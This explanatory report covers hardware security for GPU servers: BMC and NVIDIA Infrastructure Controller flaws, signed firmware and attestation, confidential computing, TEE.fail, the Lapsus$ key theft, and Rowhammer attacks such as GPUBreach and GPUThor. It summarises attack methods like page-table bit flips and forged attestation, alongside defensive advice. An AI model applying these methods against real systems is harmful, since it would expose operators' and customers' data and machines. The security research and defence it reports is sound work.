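Operators can update many servers at the same time, but each update takes a server out of use for well over an hour, so operators have a reason to delay firmware fixes until planned maintenance. This delay leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

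### NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller

Large providers use software to manage their BMCs. NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo) prepares servers for customers, tests them, updates their firmware and wipes them afterwards. It also manages the BMCs' usernames and passwords, according to NVIDIA's *Overview*. A flaw in NICo could therefore affect every server at a site.

On 22 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NICo: one critical, five high and eight medium. They affect all versions up to 1.9, and version 2.0 fixes them, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, has a score of 9.8 and involves built-in credentials, which are login details such as a password or key written into the software. Built-in credentials are usually the same in every copy, and an operator cannot safely change them without a new version.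 Because NICo is open source, an attacker may have been able to find them by reading the code.

The high-rated flaws include an important function that required no login and an SQL injection, in which the database runs an attacker's input as a command. What an intruder would gain depends on which part of NICo they could enter, but in the worst case they could copy the BMC passwords for the whole site. Copied passwords would still work after version 2.0 is installed, so operators should also replace the BMC passwords if untrusted people could have reached their NICo.

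### When a server passes to the next customer

Many AI companies rent bare-metal servers, whole machines without a hypervisor. According to NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, they separate customers best but cost the most, so virtual machines probably suit most needs. A bare-metal customer has full control of the host and may try to change firmware that the next customer will depend on. A virtual machine's hypervisor makes this much harder.

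In its 2019 Cloudborne research, Eclypsium found that an attacker could place code in a rented server's BMC and that the code could remain when the provider gave the server to another customer. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* applies this finding to GPU clouds, which also rent the same servers to successive customers.

A customer may be able to reach the BMC without using the management network. Unless the provider blocks the internal connection between the host and the BMC, someone with full rights on the host can use it to send the BMC commands. NVIDIA's DGX B200 guide, for example, gives a single command that restarts the BMC from the host.

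NICo blocks this connection and stops the host from reaching its BMC over the network. When a customer leaves, NICo starts the server from a clean image and runs a series of checks described in NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*.

| What the last customer may leave | What NICo does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disks | Erases them, and keeps the server out of use if erasing an NVMe disk fails | The provider can approve exceptions |
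| Data in the host's memory | Checks a setting that tells the server to overwrite memory when it restarts | Confirms the setting, not the result |
| Access to the old customer's network | Moves the server back to the provider's network | None stated |
| Outdated firmware | Compares versions with the provider's standard | Altered firmware could report the expected version |
| Altered start-up code | Compares measurements of the code with trusted values | Optional, and the provider can choose not to enforce the result |
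| Other altered firmware | Nothing automatic; the provider's staff can reflash it by hand | Only if the provider's own rules require it |

NICo thus always deals with leftover data, but a provider can skip the checks most likely to find altered firmware. A provider that skips them relies mainly on the lock that keeps customers away from the BMC. This is reasonable as long as the lock works, because a customer who cannot reach the BMC cannot change its firmware. If the lock fails on even one server, the provider may not find out.

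Lost rental time is one reason not to reflash every server between customers. If reflashing takes 80 minutes, as in the DGX B200 example, a provider that rents a server for one day at a time loses about 5% of its rental time. With one-month rentals, the loss is below 0.2%. Providers could therefore reflash after every long rental. After short ones, it makes more sense to measure the firmware every time and reflash only when the measurement looks wrong.

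Customers can ask about these practices before they rent. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, operates the BMCs of its bare-metal servers itself and blocks the customer's operating system from accessing the network processor. It also gives customers access to the TPM, a security chip that records measurements of start-up code, so they can make some checks themselves. But a TPM on the motherboard may not cover the firmware of the BMC or the HMC, so customers should ask which components the measurements include.

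### How much an isolated management network helps

Operators normally put BMCs on a separate management network. Some argue that a flaw in a BMC's login page is not urgent if nobody outside that network can connect to the BMC.

The available counts partly support this. Using Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed controllers that might have the MegaRAC flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that Eclypsium warned the 2023 MegaRAC flaws could affect millions of devices. Even if the total were only one million, the exposed share would be about 0.1%, so most operators evidently do keep their BMCs off the public internet.

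The count could be too high, because some of the 1,000 controllers may already have had the fix, or too low, because a scan at a single moment misses controllers that were offline or that blocked it. AI operators with expensive GPUs also sometimes leave internal tools open. The 2026 scans for open GPU monitoring pages found more than 2,000 servers whose pages anyone could read, although those pages do not control the servers.

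An internet scan cannot count the BMCs that an attacker could reach from inside. An intruder on a host may be able to use the internal connection, and one who takes over an administrator's laptop can use the management network directly. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker who controls one BMC could send commands to all the others on the same part of the network.

Isolation is still worth having, because it also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. It justifies testing a BMC update for a week or two before installing it everywhere, but not delaying it for a year. Operators can make isolation much stronger by blocking traffic between BMCs, turning off the connection from the host where they do not need it, and letting only a few management machines connect. Those machines, including any that run NICo, need updates first, because an attacker who takes over one can reach every BMC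 it manages.

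## Signed firmware, attestation and control of the signing keys

Signed firmware carries a cryptographic signature from the vendor, and the chip runs it only if the signature is valid. The vendor signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. This stops most forged firmware, as long as the check works and the private key stays secret. Supermicro needed three attempts to get its check working.

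### A secure start, step by step

On an H100, the chip checks its firmware in stages. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, give the order:

1. When the GPU gets power, boot code fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the same firmware.
2. This firmware runs the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which checks the first part of the GSP's firmware, and that part checks and loads the rest.
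3. The GSP checks and starts SEC2, another security processor. NVIDIA has not published how this step works.

If a check fails, the next stage does not run. The hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, according to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

Signatures alone do not stop an attacker from loading old firmware. Suppose version 5 has a serious flaw and version 6 fixes it. Both have valid signatures, so an attacker who controls the driver could load version 5 and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, a chip can store the lowest version it will accept, often in fuses that it can burn but never restore. Once that minimum is set to 6, the chip rejects version 5.

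The drawback is that operators cannot return to older firmware if the new version causes trouble. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of its confidential computing features who install HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Operators have sometimes had reason to go back. Version 1.6.0 fixed the HMC flaw in Hopper boards, but in one confidential mode it could make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up. Returning to an older version would have restored the HMC flaw. NVIDIA addressed the start-up problem with a newer version, 1.7.0.

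A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's key signed exactly this file. It does not prove that the code is safe, since every firmware version that NVIDIA later had to fix had a valid signature. It also does not cover the device's settings or prevent an attacker from taking over the firmware after it has started.

The code that checks firmware can also use weak cryptography. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check their microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog.

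### MOLE: Mali firmware without a signature check

Arm's Mali GPUs contain a small processor that schedules work, much like NVIDIA's GSP. The host's driver loads this processor's firmware when the GPU starts. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that the GPU ran altered firmware without checking it.

This let them defeat a kind of trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the operating system's kernel. Researchers have built several of these for GPUs, including StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE. These designs leave the driver outside the environment to keep the trusted code small. Data passes through the driver encrypted, and the environment decrypts it only after blocking the rest of the system from accessing the memory.

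The designers treated the GPU's small processor as part of the GPU, so it could still reach protected memory. Lu and colleagues tested this by making altered firmware write a recognisable number, first to ordinary memory and then to protected memory, and both writes worked. Malicious firmware could therefore wait until the data was decrypted and then read it.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the attack copies data at more than 40 megabytes a second. At that rate, an attacker could copy a 2-gigabyte model in about 50 seconds. The firmware could also change a model's results, for example by making it misclassify an image, while everything appeared to work normally.

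The attacker first needs control of the kernel or the driver, which is realistic on phones because attackers have repeatedly gained it through flaws in GPU drivers. On a phone without a protected environment such as StrongBox, CAGE or MyTEE, such an attacker can already read the GPU's data and gains little from MOLE. These three are research systems, so MOLE matters most as a warning to companies that want to build similar products.

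Lu and colleagues also describe a weak supply chain. Arm gives the firmware under confidentiality agreements to chip and device makers, who pass it on to developers and users. Outsiders cannot inspect the source code. Some companies put the firmware on GitHub, where an attacker could publish a convincing fake. AMD, by contrast, does not let its GPUs run modified scheduling firmware, and NVIDIA has a processor that verifies firmware.

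### FAARM: a proposed defence

Hasan's design, FAARM, moves the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the kernel cannot change. It works as follows:

1. The vendor signs the firmware together with a short file that states its version.
2. The driver passes both to the secure monitor.
3. The monitor computes a hash of the firmware and checks the signature with a stored public key.
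4. It compares the version with a stored counter.
5. It copies the firmware to the GPU's small processor and locks that memory, so that the driver cannot swap the firmware between the check and its use.
6. It sets the counter to the new version.

In 50 attempts with each type of firmware, FAARM accepted all the genuine firmware and rejected all the altered and outdated firmware. Checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking the memory took 0.22, for a total of 1.56 milliseconds. Hasan puts the normal start-up time of a GPU at more than 100 milliseconds, so the two steps would add less than 2% to it.

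For these tests, Hasan simulated the driver, the monitor and the firmware in Python and C on Google Colab, a cloud service for running programs, and kept the version counter in an ordinary file. The tests did not use a Mali GPU, so the timings come from a cloud computer instead of a phone. The perfect scores are also weak evidence, because a program that rejects a bad signature once will normally reject it all 50 times.

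FAARM's published version rule has a mistake that a test on real hardware would probably have exposed. FAARM accepts firmware only if its version is higher than the counter, then raises the counter to that version. If a phone loads version 7 and restarts, the counter is already at 7, so FAARM would reject the same genuine firmware. The rule must also accept a version equal to the counter.

It is harder to say how much trusted code a real device would need. Lu and colleagues count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with about 5,000 for an entire protected environment of this kind. A signature check alone takes much less code, but the monitor must also load the firmware safely, which the driver does now. Hasan's simulation cannot show how much of the driver's code would have to move into the monitor. Hasan also notes that without a hardware lock on the memory, software can't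 fully prevent tampering during a power cycle.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA uses a similar chain of checks in its confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud provider that owns the server. The mode needs an Intel or AMD processor that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, and it extends this protection to the GPU.

| Part of the GPU | Job in confidential mode |
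|---|---|
| FSP | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GSP | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| SEC2 | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data that leaves the GPU's protected memory and decrypt data that enters it |

The set-up combines work by the provider, the GPU and the customer's virtual machine:

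1. The provider turns on the mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU goes through its secure start. A firewall then hides most of its control registers from the host and closes off most of its memory, for example 90%.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a secret, from which they derive the encryption keys. On an H100 there are 44: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines.
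4. The customer's software checks the GPU's attestation, a signed report of its firmware and settings.
5. If the report is acceptable, the customer's programs can run.
6. Afterwards, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys.

In the basic form of this mode, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. The driver encrypts data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected memory. Each message has a tag that reveals any change, and a counter makes a message fail if an attacker resends it.

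Confidential computing mode also limits what an attacker can do through the BMC. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks every route from the BMC to customer data and lets the BMC read only basic information about the card's health. An attacker who controls the BMC could still switch off the server, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine will keep running.

### What the experiments found

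Gu and colleagues changed NVIDIA's open kernel driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, and inspected the shared memory from the host, as a dishonest provider could. They found that encryption covered the important data but not all of the information around it.

| What passes between the virtual machine and the GPU | Protection | What the host can still learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP and its replies | Contents encrypted | Read the queue's headers, and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands |
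| Data transfers with the GSP | Contents encrypted | Tell large transfers from small ones by their duration |
| First commands that set up memory management | Signed, not encrypted | Read them, but not change them unnoticed |
| Commands to wipe memory | Signed, not encrypted | Read them and alter the signal that wiping has finished |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted | See when the GPU adds a report |

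The researchers timed 4,394 transfers. Those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. The host might use such differences to infer what the virtual machine is doing.

The closed parts of the system limit these findings. Some registers stay readable in this mode, and outsiders do not know what most of them do. NVIDIA's CUDA driver is also closed, so although the researchers saw it collect the right kinds of keys, they had to infer how it protects models and programs in transit.

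None of the experiments recovered a model or a user's text. In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For most customers, that protection is still far better than the ordinary mode, in which the host can read the GPU's memory.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and mention no reply in their paper. A newer driver uses separate keys for wiping memory, where an earlier one reused a general key, but NVIDIA may have made this change for reasons unrelated to the report. The researchers mainly recommended encrypting the remaining headers and making the timing less revealing.

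Customers who need several GPUs also have to check the GPU generation. On Hopper servers, one virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a protected mode, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, so someone who could tap those links could read it. Blackwell encrypts the links.

### How attestation compares firmware with reference values

Attestation lets a customer check a GPU without relying on the provider's word. During manufacturing, NVIDIA puts a unique private key in each chip. The chip uses this key to vouch for a second key, which signs the report. A program called a verifier, usually inside the customer's virtual machine, then makes these checks:

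1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 records. Each can hold a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
4. It reads the versions of the driver and the board firmware from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions.
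5. It compares the hashes. If one does not match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

In the fourth step, the verifier compares each firmware version with reference values for that same version, so old firmware with known flaws can still match.

**Example – a genuine driver that is out of date**

A hospital lets a software company process patient data on an H100. The company's virtual machine uses driver 535.104.05, which appears in an example from the IETF, an internet standards body. NVIDIA has published reference values for this driver, and the hashes match them. But the driver lacks the May 2026 fixes, which R535 received only in version 535.309.01.

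The hospital can reject the driver by setting its own minimum version. Otherwise, it depends on NVIDIA to revoke the certificate for the old reference values.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status means that the driver or board firmware is no longer usable and the customer must change to another version. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, and its *GPU Claims*, which explains the fields in an attestation result, lists a warning for that case. Customers should decide beforehand whether their software will stop on this warning, because a program that checks only for a pass could ignore it.

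The checks also depend on NVIDIA's online services. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run themselves, but the verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An isolated network, like that of the financial company with 11 Dell servers, cannot complete these checks in the normal way.

Attestation can fail for reasons other than an attack. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it, which changes the hashes in the attestation report. NVIDIA warns that attestation can then fail with driver versions from 550.0 to 550.90.12. Operators should investigate such failures before removing a GPU, but should not make a habit of ignoring them.

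### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on. The attacker puts a small circuit, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that the parts cost less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the host's kernel, after which the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

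The attack works because the memory encryption produces the same result each time a processor writes the same value to the same address. Intel (2025) explains that an attacker who watches the memory can build a dictionary linking encrypted values to the original ones. NVIDIA's encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU avoids this weakness because a counter makes each encrypted message different.

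With this method, the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and could then sign false reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to break the GPU's own key. According to The Hacker News (2025), this let them run AI programs outside any protected environment while customers would see a valid attestation.

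Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper, updated two months before TEE.fail appeared, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but also lists a goal of stopping interposers on memory connections, the kind of device TEE.fail uses. Customers should not count on NVIDIA meeting that goal until processor makers change how they encrypt memory.

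TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, while WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from a few weeks earlier, worked only on the older DDR4. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging attestation reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. WireTap's discoverers advised networks that rely on such reports not to let just anyone add machines.

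Customers who rent GPUs to process valuable data should also find out who has physical access to the server, even if its attestation is valid. At a large cloud company, an outside attacker would have to get into the building, open a server and take control of its kernel. A dishonest employee might manage this, but guards, cameras and locked racks make it difficult. On a marketplace where strangers rent out their own machines, the owner already controls the hardware and the kernel.

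### The certificates that Lapsus$ stole

An attacker who steals a vendor's private signing key can sign code that passes the signature check. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and took what it said was about a terabyte of data. It demanded that NVIDIA remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards and publish its drivers' source code. NVIDIA confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had taken employees' login details and internal information.

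The files Lapsus$ released included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs signed with them, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely.

Windows could still load drivers signed with these certificates. An expiry date limits when a company may sign new software, but does not normally stop older software from working. Otherwise, a computer could lose its graphics driver on the day the certificate expired. Microsoft had required its own signature on new drivers since 2016, but it exempted drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Windows did not reliably check when a driver was signed, so attackers could pass off new malware as an old driver.

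Revoking the certificates was complicated because genuine NVIDIA drivers also depended on them. Administrators could instead set rules for which NVIDIA drivers Windows would load. The theft helped attackers who were already inside a computer get code into the kernel, where they could switch off security software. It did not by itself give anyone a way in, because installing a driver normally requires administrator rights.

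NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware with different keys, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained them. Stealing a firmware key would be much worse, because the thief could sign firmware for every GPU that accepts that key, and owners might not be able to replace a public key fixed in the silicon.

Attestation would provide some protection even if a firmware signing key were stolen. Forged firmware would have a different hash from the one in NVIDIA's reference values, so a verifier would reject it despite its valid signature. This works only if the code that measures the firmware is still genuine and the thief cannot also sign false reference values. Vendors therefore have good reason to keep the keys that sign firmware separate from those that sign reference values, under the control of different people.

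### Who could disable a chip remotely

Whoever holds the firmware keys can decide what the chip does. A signed update could slow a GPU down, make it send out data or stop it from starting. But the update still has to reach the chip. On a data-centre server, the operator normally installs the driver and its GSP firmware, and NVIDIA needs no connection to the machine. To disable chips quickly, a vendor would need a hidden function already in place or control over an automatic update system.

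NVIDIA already has a limited power of this kind through attestation. If it revoked the certificate for a GPU or a driver version, every customer whose software requires valid attestation would have to stop using that GPU or driver. The GPU would still work in ordinary mode.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed for China to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US politicians for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that NVIDIA had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

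NVIDIA denied the allegation. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. Reber argued that criminals and hostile states would eventually find any secret way in. He distinguished secret access from features such as finding a lost phone, which the owner knows about and controls.

Outsiders cannot fully determine whether NVIDIA's GPUs contain a hidden switch, because the GSP firmware is closed and attestation confirms only that a GPU runs what NVIDIA released. Attestation therefore protects customers from a dishonest cloud provider but not from NVIDIA. However, a hidden switch would be a huge commercial risk for the company, since a single discovery could drive away customers everywhere. Without evidence of such a switch, NVIDIA's denial is more believable than the accusation, though a government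 has reason to want more than a denial for its most important systems.

### Checking where a chip is

The US proposals behind China's questions are meant to catch smuggled chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Sellers would also have to report diverted chips. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from booting. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. In December of that year, NVIDIA said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

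A location check can measure how long a chip's server takes to reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server replies within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented B200. The test used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of devices that measure internet connections, and placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. It also ruled out all 11 false locations. The method needs no special rights on the server and no key from NVIDIA, so a customer could use it to check a cloud provider's claims.

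An accuracy of 44 kilometres is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, but not always from Johor, the Malaysian data-centre region just across the border. A smuggler could also leave an ordinary computer at the approved address to answer the messages. Making the reply depend on a key inside the GPU prevents the computer from answering by itself. It could still forward each message to a GPU elsewhere, but the extra distance would cause a detectable delay.

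Supporters of location checks can argue that the checks add little danger if the chip only signs a reply, because the GPU can already sign attestation reports and the check needs no access to the customer's data. Owners could also use it to find stolen hardware. Opponents point out that any new function in privileged code can have flaws, and that a database of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies and thieves. Smugglers could disconnect their servers, so a check that owners can switch off would mostly track honest customers.

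Remote disabling is much more dangerous because the chip would have to carry out a shutdown command against its owner's wishes, and anyone who stole the right key could shut down thousands of servers at once. The Lapsus$ theft shows that even a large chip company can lose signing keys. A licence that expires unless the vendor renews it would avoid the need for a shutdown command, but an outage at the vendor or a political dispute could then stop hospitals and companies from using chips they had bought legally.

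Buyers who fear hidden functions can keep their servers off the internet and inspect the traffic of those that must connect. They can also test new firmware before installing it. If they never update, they keep the flaws that NVIDIA has fixed and publicly described, which are a more certain danger than a hidden function that nobody has found.

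## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory, which updates cannot fully fix

Signatures and attestation cover the code that a GPU loads, but an attacker can also change the GPU's memory after that code has started. Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory without permission to write to it. It exploits a physical weakness in memory chips, so a driver update can limit the damage but cannot remove the cause.

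### How Rowhammer works

GPUs and computers keep most of their data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Opening a row makes a little charge leak from the rows next to it.

Charge also leaks away by itself, so the memory regularly refreshes every row to restore it. GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation cards, refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. If a program opens one row often enough in that time, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program only has to read its own memory to flip a bit that may belong to somebody else.

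Memory makers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers open many other rows as decoys. This leaves them less time to open the row whose neighbours they want to corrupt.

### What ECC can and cannot repair

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. NVIDIA's workstation cards use a code that can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

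**Example – one, two and three flipped bits**

A simple code with the same limits stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the memory should hold 0000.

| Bits flipped | Memory now holds | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closer of the two valid values |
| Two | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot repair it, because both valid values are equally close |
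| Three | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong, and reports a successful correction |

NVIDIA's code needs much less space than this one because it stores only one byte of check data for every 16 bytes of data. Thousands of bit flips do no harm as long as no two are in the same 16-byte block.

### GPUHammer and NVIDIA's first advice

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, demonstrated the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The researchers caused up to eight bit flips across four banks, or sections, of an RTX A6000's memory. One flip was enough to cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

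A single flipped bit can do so much damage because of how models store their weights. A common format uses 16 bits per weight, some of which hold an exponent, as in scientific notation. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which distorts everything the model calculates from it.

NVIDIA responded with a security notice on 9 July 2025, according to an article from The Register forwarded to a mailing list by Nussbacher (2025) in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The company advised customers to make sure ECC was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell. The advice was good at the time because ECC could correct a few scattered flips.

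### Three attacks on page tables

In April 2026, researchers presented GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, three attacks that did more than damage a model. They corrupted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

A bit flip can make an entry in an attacker's page table point to the wrong place in memory. If that place contains another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. Much of the work in these attacks is getting the GPU to put its page tables where a flip will have this effect.

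Two independent teams developed GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks took control of the host computer through NVIDIA Ampere-generation cards, but only with the IOMMU off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Many computers leave this protection off by default. The attacks also confirm that bit flips in GPU memory occur on more than one laboratory's equipment.

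GPUBreach, from the Toronto group, also worked with the IOMMU on. Before attacking the host, Lin and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with full access to the GPU's memory:

- They stole secret keys from a program that used NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. The keys were in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, and the attack recovered 44 of them in 1,000 attempts.
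- They changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.
- They copied about 16 gigabytes of language model weights in a minute and a half.

The paper's reviewers thought that the first two demonstrations added little, since an attacker who can read and write all of the GPU's memory can obviously do both. But the change to cuBLAS shows a gap in a common safety check. An operator who compares a model's weights with the original would find nothing wrong, because the attacker has changed the code that uses the weights.

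### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

The IOMMU cannot check what the GPU writes to memory shared with the driver. Normally, only trusted parts of the GPU, such as the GSP, write messages there. NVIDIA's programmers evidently relied on this, and the driver used many values in the messages without checking them. Lin and colleagues used their control of the page tables to replace genuine messages with false ones.

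The attackers exploited a case where the driver copied a message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. An overlong message overwrote the kernel data next to the buffer, which let them gain full control of the host. They also read the driver's source code and found dozens of other places where it used values from the GPU without proper checks. Some of the code had checks, but only for debugging, and the released driver didn't include them.

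The attacker also has to find out where certain data is in the kernel's memory, and Lin and colleagues assumed that another leak would reveal this. They demonstrated the complete attack, with real bit flips, on only one card. With simulated flips, the attack on the host also worked on a laptop with an RTX 3080 and on an L4 server GPU. It worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

GPUBreach therefore combines two separate flaws:

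| | Flaw in the memory | Flaw in the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The memory chips on the card | The kernel driver on the host |
| What an attacker gains | Control of the GPU's memory | Control of the host, after taking control of the GPU |
| Products affected | Some cards with GDDR6 | Potentially any NVIDIA GPU that uses an affected driver |
| Possible remedy | New hardware; ECC makes attacks harder | A driver that checks what the GPU sends |

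The driver flaw would be worth fixing even without Rowhammer, because an attacker who took over a GPU another way, such as through a firmware flaw, could use the same unchecked messages to reach the host.

### Whether a later driver fixed the flaw

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, which suggests that it saw GPUBreach mainly as a memory problem.

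NVIDIA has not publicly linked any driver fix or CVE to GPUBreach. In late August 2026, NVIDIA's list of CVEs reported by outside researchers credited none to the GPUBreach team. NVIDIA could still have fixed the flaw, since a company can do so without assigning a CVE or crediting anyone.

One flaw from the May 2026 bulletin is a possible match. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the Windows and Linux drivers that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. The fixed versions include 580.159.03, which is newer than any version Lin and colleagues tested. But the description is so short that it would fit many other driver bugs, and the September bulletin also included out-of-bounds writes.

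Someone could check whether the newest driver contains the fix by reading the source code of NVIDIA's open Linux kernel modules, since the GPUBreach paper identifies where the checks were missing. Until someone publishes the result, operators should install the newest driver in case it contains the fix, but not rely on it for protection.

Adding one check is easy. The proposed patch *gpu* uses a few lines to reject any message longer than 1,024 bytes from the GPU's security processor in Nova, a separate Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. It is harder to find every place that needs a check in a driver as large as NVIDIA's, and to keep new code from leaving checks out.

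### GPUThor

ECC stopped all of these attacks. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a stronger attack could get past it. Earlier attacks had opened the important row and the decoys about equally often. When researchers tried to open one row more often, the GPU merged many of the repeated requests into one. *GPUThor* describes a way to prevent this merging and reports that the memory's own defence acts much less often than other researchers had assumed.

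The new method opens the important row up to 110,000 times in 32 milliseconds, compared with about 17,000 for GPUHammer's method. On the cards the team tested, the weakest cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings, so GPUHammer's rate was barely enough to flip any bits.

The next table shows the results for four banks on each card, after a day of testing per bank with ECC off. The attack times include the search for a suitable bit flip.

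| Card | Flips, GPUHammer's method | Flips, GPUThor | Attack time, GPUHammer's method | Attack time, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

Across the four cards, the team found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three. Cards of different models can therefore differ a lot. Two cards of the same model might too, but the team did not test this.

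**Example – why more flips defeat ECC**

If flips occur at random, the number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the total number of flips. GDDRHammer caused about 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. At that rate, the expected number of blocks with two flips on the whole 48-gigabyte card is about 0.2, so there would probably be none.

GPUThor caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, 150 times as many. At that rate, the expected number of blocks with two flips in the half gigabyte that the team tested is about 49, and the team found 53.

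### What happened with ECC on

The team tested GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which was in their own laboratory. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider did not let the team enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over the host from all four cards despite ECC, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000. The other three also had blocks with two bit flips, so ECC would probably not fully protect them either.

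| | Two flips in a block | Three flips in a block |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in four banks | 94, or about one an hour | 1 |
| Cases suitable for an attack | 26 | 1 |
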